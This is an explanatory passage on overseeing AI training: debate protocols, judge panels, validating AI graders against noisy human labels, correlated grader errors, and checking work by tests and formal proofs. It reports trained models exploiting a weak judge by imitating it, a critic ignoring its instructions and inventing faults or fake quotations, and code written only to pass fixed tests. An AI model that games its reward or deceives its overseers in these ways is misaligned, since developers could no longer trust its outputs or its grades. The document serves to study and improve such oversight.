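Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short attack on the solution, and the judge then gave eight verdicts. The proposer, which wrote the solution, received the share of verdicts in its favour as its reward, and the critic received the rest. The same model learned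 both roles, and neither reward used the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). It probably matters more that debate kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so needs a method that remains safe if training runs too long. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, as Wang's models did, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic.

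Debate needed restrictions to work. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it with a rule like this. But a short limit also prevents the critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

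Training with this reward also led the critic to disregard its instructions. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious faults, but it received more reward for objecting, and by late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Human judges could expect the same behaviour, so they would face invented faults here too.

Extra rounds may be worthwhile when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. When the proposer could reply, the judge stayed accurate for longer, and the trained model was almost as accurate as it was with one critique and the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' result.

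It is unclear how far these findings apply to human judges, because the judge was a model from the same family as the debaters and every problem had one correct answer. Kenton and colleagues discuss a related experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training also made answers more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Debate training also takes more steps than ordinary training, partly because half of each batch trains the critic.

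### Allowing for judges who are wrong

A protocol proposed in 2025 assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, rather than always right about what they check. It also assumes that nobody knows which questions they get wrong. The critic may choose any set of questions up to that share, and if the debate reaches one of them, the critic's answer replaces the judge's.

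This gives the critic the benefit of the doubt about every possible human mistake. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can overrule the judge on 100 of them. A proposer whose case depends on one human judgment will lose, because the critic will overrule that judgment. The proposer might win with 101 separate lines of evidence, each sufficient alone and based on a different question, because the critic can't overrule them all. In theory, with unlimited computing power on both sides, the proposer can win exactly when some argument for its claim would survive any errors of this size.

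The protocol would copy the critic at the start and ask the copy about each question separately, to stop the critic from changing its choices to suit the debate. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it overrules the judge too often.

A debate protocol that assumes people are wrong about 1% of questions has to specify which questions it means. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a debater trained to win will learn to steer towards the questions people get wrong if confusing the judge helps it win. If every dispute ends on one of those questions, the judge is wrong every time. The developer can record the questions the debaters actually ask and measure the error rate on those instead, but it then has to assume that people are right about nearly all of them, including some that no person would have thought to ask.

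Commenters on the proposal objected that nobody can measure ε without knowing the right answers, which are missing for the questions where debate is most needed. On some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time could provide a better answer to compare with the judge's. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until honest proposers can no longer win useful debates, then lower it slightly. This would find the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

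Another objection is that the proposer can lose when defending a true claim about a narrow subject. If only 50 of the 10,000 questions bear on the claim, the critic can overrule the judge on all 50, and the proposer will lose even if people would have answered them all correctly.

### Panels with different blind spots

Debaters can exploit judges' errors less easily when the judges don't all make the same ones. Carro and colleagues describe an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that diverse juries may make dishonest debaters less likely to win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. If each judge is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine judges is wrong on about 0.09%.

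A panel only partly solves the problem of steering. In a calculation with a million correct steps, a critic facing the panel of nine would still have about 900 steps that most of the judges would wrongly reject. These steps would be harder to find, but a capable critic might learn to find them. And if most of the panel shares a blind spot, as with Paul's habit, adding judges barely reduces the number of such steps.

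Carro and colleagues provide some evidence from panels of AI judges. When seven judges built on various models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Outnumbered judges in the panels of copies gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6%), while those in the varied panels gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% versus 11.1%).

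The varied judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the gain may not come from using different models. The researchers didn't test voting in varied panels, although voting worked better than discussion for people. Mixing people with models could add more variety, since Shi and colleagues found less overlap between people's mistakes and a model's than between two models' mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss debates with two AI models, human accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, a rise that could be due to chance. But they instructed each model to defend one of the two statements, which made the models extra debaters, so the experiment didn't test a panel in which people and models judge independently.

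## Handing judgments to AI graders and checking the graders

Debate can make each judgment quicker, but a developer may need millions of judgments. The developer can hand most of them to an AI grader. People write the criteria, label a sample of outputs and compare the grader's labels with their own. If the labels match well enough, the grader labels the remaining outputs alone.

### How people check a grader

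Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They rewrote multiple-choice exam questions as open-ended ones and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the models' answers. To check the grading, six medical experts judged a sample of answers from four other models, with the official answer beside each one. After discarding unclear questions and the labels of one expert, which stood out from the rest, the researchers had 743 expert judgments to compare with the grader's.

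Kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.649. The published totals imply that they agreed on about 84% of answers. The grader accepted roughly 83 answers that the experts had rejected and rejected 33 that the experts had accepted, which raised the pass rate from 30% to 36%.

The experts' kappa of 0.921 makes the grader look much less reliable than a person, but it comes from only 15 shared items, and removing an outlier raises agreement whether or not the outlier was wrong. A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements with the grader. The grader relied heavily on overlap with the official answer and often missed mistakes in additional material. The experts also marked answers down for poor Polish, and some rejected answers addressed a reasonable reading of the question that the official answer didn't cover. Clearer criteria could settle the disagreements over language and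 interpretation, but relying on overlap and missing mistakes are weaknesses in the grader.

The wording of the criteria can change a grader's accuracy too. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models decide whether solutions were correct by comparing them with a reference answer. Telling one model to be lenient lowered its accuracy from 87% to 77%, while a stronger model's accuracy barely changed. Another model was right 96% of the time on mathematics but 59% on general reasoning. A developer should therefore test the grader with the final wording, on the kinds of items it will grade, and repeat the test after changing either.

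### Cost and speed

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, paid $4,078 for human labels on seven datasets. Each dataset had 1,500 items with five labels per item, so a label cost about 8 cents. They also built a team of AI annotators and improved its instructions by showing the team its mistakes, which cost an average of $101 per dataset for the four text datasets.

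Leaving out the cost of human labels makes the AI team look far cheaper than it was. The researchers used 200 human-labeled items from each dataset to improve the team and 1,000 to test it. At 8 cents a label, labeling those items cost about $470, which brings the total to $570 before the cost of running the models. Having people label all 1,500 items cost about $580. The AI team saves money only on larger jobs, because the same human sample can check a grader that labels a million items.

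On average, the AI team's label matched the labels of at least two of the five people on 75% of items, compared with 89% for a person judged the same way. The quality of the AI team's labels varied widely by task. The team almost equalled people at recognising private information about diseases (93.5% against 93.9%) but did far worse at extracting medical terms (36% against 83%).

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the speed and cost of several AI graders on the same 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 16 minutes and cost about $20, or 0.4 cents a judgment. Jev, a model that only returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, took 29 seconds and cost 6 cents in total. One person spending a minute on each judgment would need 83 hours.

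### When the human labels are wrong

Mistakes in the human labels distort a grader's score, just as mistakes in an answer key distort a model's. If the human labels are right on 85 of 100 items, a perfect grader scores only 85%.

| Grader | Actually right | Agrees with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong on 10% of items, independently of people | 90% | 78% |
| Repeats 12 of the 15 human mistakes and makes 3 of its own | 85% | 94% |

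The third AI grader gets the best score even though it is the least accurate. If the annotators share Paul's bias toward long, confident answers, this test will favour a grader with the same bias. A grader that scores 85% against these labels could have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 100%.

If the annotators' errors are random, taking the majority of three labels would raise the human sample's accuracy to about 94%, and a perfect grader's score would rise with it. If the annotators all make the same mistakes, the third AI grader would keep its advantage.

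As with adjudication between annotators, an expert who settles the disagreements between a grader and the labels also needs to see a random sample of the items on which they agree. The third grader disagrees with the labels on six items, and the expert would side with the grader on three of them. A developer who assumed that the other 94 labels were correct would conclude that the grader is right 97% of the time, when it is right 85% of the time.

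### Working back from flags to faults

Reviewers who look for faults also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose they catch 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flag 10% of good ones. If they flag 14% of all outputs, the same correction as for ordinary annotators gives the true rate:

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are faulty. The reviewers flag 45 of the faulty outputs and 95 good ones, so only about a third of their 140 flags are right.

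These labels would make a poor standard for testing a grader. A perfect grader would flag the 50 faulty outputs, of which the reviewers flagged 45. If the reviewers' 140 flags were treated as correct, that grader would appear to catch only 45 of 140 faults, or 32%. A developer might replace it with a worse grader that shares the reviewers' false alarms.

When faults are rare, the corrected fault rate depends mostly on how often reviewers wrongly flag good outputs. If reviewers catch 80% of faults instead of 90%, the estimate rises from 5% to 5.7%. It falls to 2.6% if they wrongly flag 12% of good outputs instead of 10%, and rises to 7.3% if they wrongly flag 8%. Testing the reviewers on 200 outputs known to be good leaves a standard error of about 2 percentage points in their false-alarm rate. That uncertainty alone means the true fault rate could be anywhere from roughly zero to 10%.

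The developer also has to measure these error rates on the kind of outputs it wants to correct. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that reach the right answer by guessing or searching instead of by a valid derivation. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, with one expert per solution. A panel of AI graders then checked many more solutions for the same fault.

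On the experts' sample, the panel flagged 32.4% of solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%. The panel caught 61% of the solutions that the experts had flagged, and about a third of its flags were on solutions the experts had passed. The totals are close only because these misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

Ren and colleagues treat the panel's flag rates as minimum estimates because the panel missed so many faults. But their figures also imply that it flagged about 17% of the solutions that experts had passed. If that rate held everywhere, the panel would flag at least 17% of any model's solutions, yet it flagged only 12.3% of those by the model Kimi-K3. The rate was probably higher in the sample that experts checked because the researchers had deliberately included extra solutions that an earlier grader had flagged, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones. The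 error rates from that sample therefore can't be used to correct the later results, which may not be minimums.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a method for developers. An AI grader labels everything, two annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample.

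In a simplified example, an AI grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. Annotators check 1,000 of them and flag 2 percentage points more than the grader did on the same outputs. An expert reviews 250 of those and flags 4 points less than the annotators did on the same 250. The corrected estimate is 12 + 2 − 4, or 10%. The full method replaces the raw labels with a prediction of the expert's verdict from the other labels, which makes the result more precise. If the prediction is poor, the estimate becomes less precise but stays correct on average.

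The developer has to choose outputs at random with known probabilities, which can differ between outputs. For example, the expert might review half of the outputs on which the annotators disagree and a tenth of those on which they agree. Each reviewed output from the first group then counts twice, and each from the second counts ten times.

The researchers tested this on simulated data, estimating how strongly a label depends on another feature of the item. The typical error was 17% lower than with the expert labels alone when the annotators were good, 10% lower in a more realistic case, and only 1% lower when the annotators were poor and the expert reviewed few items. On real Wikipedia comments, it was 15% lower, with labels from a separate panel of crowd workers treated as the truth.

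The gains may not justify buying ordinary labels just for this method. The two larger gains in the simulations equal the gain from about 21% to 46% more expert labels. At the earlier prices of $1 for an ordinary label and $15 for an expert label, two ordinary labels on each of 1,000 outputs cost $2,000, which would buy 133 more expert labels, an increase of 53%. The method makes more sense if the developer already has the ordinary labels or if experts cost more.

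For the simpler question of how common a label is, the annotators' uncorrected majority label gave smaller errors than the new method in the two harder simulations. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 57% and 43% of the time, so they overstated its certainty. The label applied to about 43% of items in these simulations, so the annotators' misses and false alarms largely cancelled out. They would not cancel for a fault found in 5% of outputs, as the reviewers' 14% flag rate showed.

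As a rough guide, Chew and Williams suggest having annotators check 10% to 20% of items and an expert review 10% to 25% of those. The method treats the expert's verdicts as correct, so any bias in them carries over to the final estimate.

### Graders that fail together

Taking a majority vote among several AI graders adds little if they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than the best of the three. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

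The three models come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the earlier formula for correlated labels, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. A panel of ten weaker graders, made from five open models with two prompts each, was equivalent to about 3.5.

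Mixing strong and weak models made the errors less correlated but didn't always make the vote more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but its majority was right on only 91.5% of the same 400 pairs. On a second dataset about safety, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three strong models.

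Counting every grader's vote as separate evidence can also make a comparison between two systems look too certain. In one set of tests with 100 items each, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they counted votes separately and 52% of the time when they counted each item once. The extra findings were correct because the answers being compared did differ in quality, but counting votes separately would produce false alarms when two systems are equally good.

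In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI graders were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In Laddha and colleagues' study, the best three-model panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The panel made about 39 more correct judgments out of nearly 65,000 but required three times as much grading.

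AI graders with very different designs can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a grader that gives no written reasoning, with three ordinary language models on 84 of Jev's errors, the 12 it was most confident about in each of seven datasets. The median verdict of the three models repeated Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. Individually, the models repeated Jev's errors 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from their general tendency to give those wrong answers.

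Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items with more than one rating, so some of these errors may be defensible. But disagreement can't explain the results for a separate set of chatbot answers about health, because physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 items. The language models still repeated Jev's mistakes there in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected.

Overlapping errors also limit a common way to save money, in which a cheap grader grades the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. With Jev as the cheap grader, this cut costs by more than half on most datasets. But it improved on the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the expensive graders would have made most of the same mistakes on the items Jev kept. Before adding a second grader, a developer should use the human sample to count how often the second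 is right where the first is wrong.

### Predicting when people will disagree

On questions of taste or values, a grader may be more useful if it predicts how people's opinions will divide, so that the developer can send the most contested items to people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether training a model to reason improves such predictions. They compared models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with models trained on human feedback. Each model predicted what share of annotators would call a post hateful, find an emotion in it or prefer one chatbot answer to another.

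The reasoning-trained models did worse than the others when opinion was divided. On items where at least a third of annotators held the minority view, they predicted the split more accurately in only 18% of matched comparisons. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Asking the other models to think step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers read a sample of responses and found that those from the reasoning-trained models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

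Neither kind of model predicted these splits well. A grader that always predicted an even split would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points on these items, while the models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which weren't told that the items were contested. But on four of the five datasets, a small model trained on thousands of human labels predicted the splits better than any of the large ones. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A developer should still check a grader's predictions of disagreement separately, because a model can be good at choosing the majority label without being able to predict how many people would object to it.

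### Faults that graders are likely to miss

A grader is likely to struggle with a problem it couldn't solve itself. Laddha and colleagues cite JudgeBench, a 2025 test on which GPT-4o did little better than guessing at choosing between answers to difficult questions. Their own graders did much better, but those graders were given the reference answer. In Ren and colleagues' study, where the graders didn't see the reference answers, the panel caught 76% of the invalid solutions in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry. The study doesn't show whether this is because the graders know less chemistry.

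A grader with a good overall score can still miss most faults on hard questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs answer easy questions and 100 answer hard ones, and each group contains 40 faulty outputs. A grader catches 36 of the faults on easy questions and 12 on hard ones, and it never flags a good output. It is right about 97% of the time but misses 28 of the 40 faults on hard questions. The developer should therefore include extra hard items in the sample that humans check, and report the share of faults the grader catches on them separately.

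### Work that a computer can check

A program can check some work by fixed rules, without a grader's judgment. The simplest check compares a final answer with a known one. It can be completely reliable about the answer but reveal little about how the model found it. Ren and colleagues found that 37.4% of solutions to the hardest problems they studied, which came from Humanity's Last Exam, reached the right answer by an invalid shortcut, compared with 2.2% for common problems.

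Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the developer wants. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the size of the primes and tested nearby numbers until it found them. Multiplying the six primes proves the answer right, since a number has only one prime factorisation. The shortcut does no harm if the developer just needs the primes, but if the developer is testing whether the model can derive them by number theory, the score is little evidence of that.

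Tests of code check more, because they run the program on many inputs, but they can't cover every input. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100, so tests that use only dates from living memory will miss the mistake. Random inputs can miss mistakes too. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. A model trained to pass a fixed set of tests may write programs that pass them without solving the problem, as often happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. So people still have to decide whether the tests cover what the program is meant to do.

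Formal proofs come closest to removing the need for human checking. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts each step only if it follows logically from earlier ones. Nobody has to check the steps by hand, and the program rejects a false step however persuasive it sounds.

The computer confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the intended claim and that the proof adds no assumptions. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that all numbers at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of exactly one half.

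Suppose someone had defined the zeta function only for numbers with a real part above 1, where its simplest formula works. The function has no zeros there, so a statement about "every zero" would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, because the proof would be valid. To notice the problem, someone would have to read the definition and know that the zeros that matter lie elsewhere.
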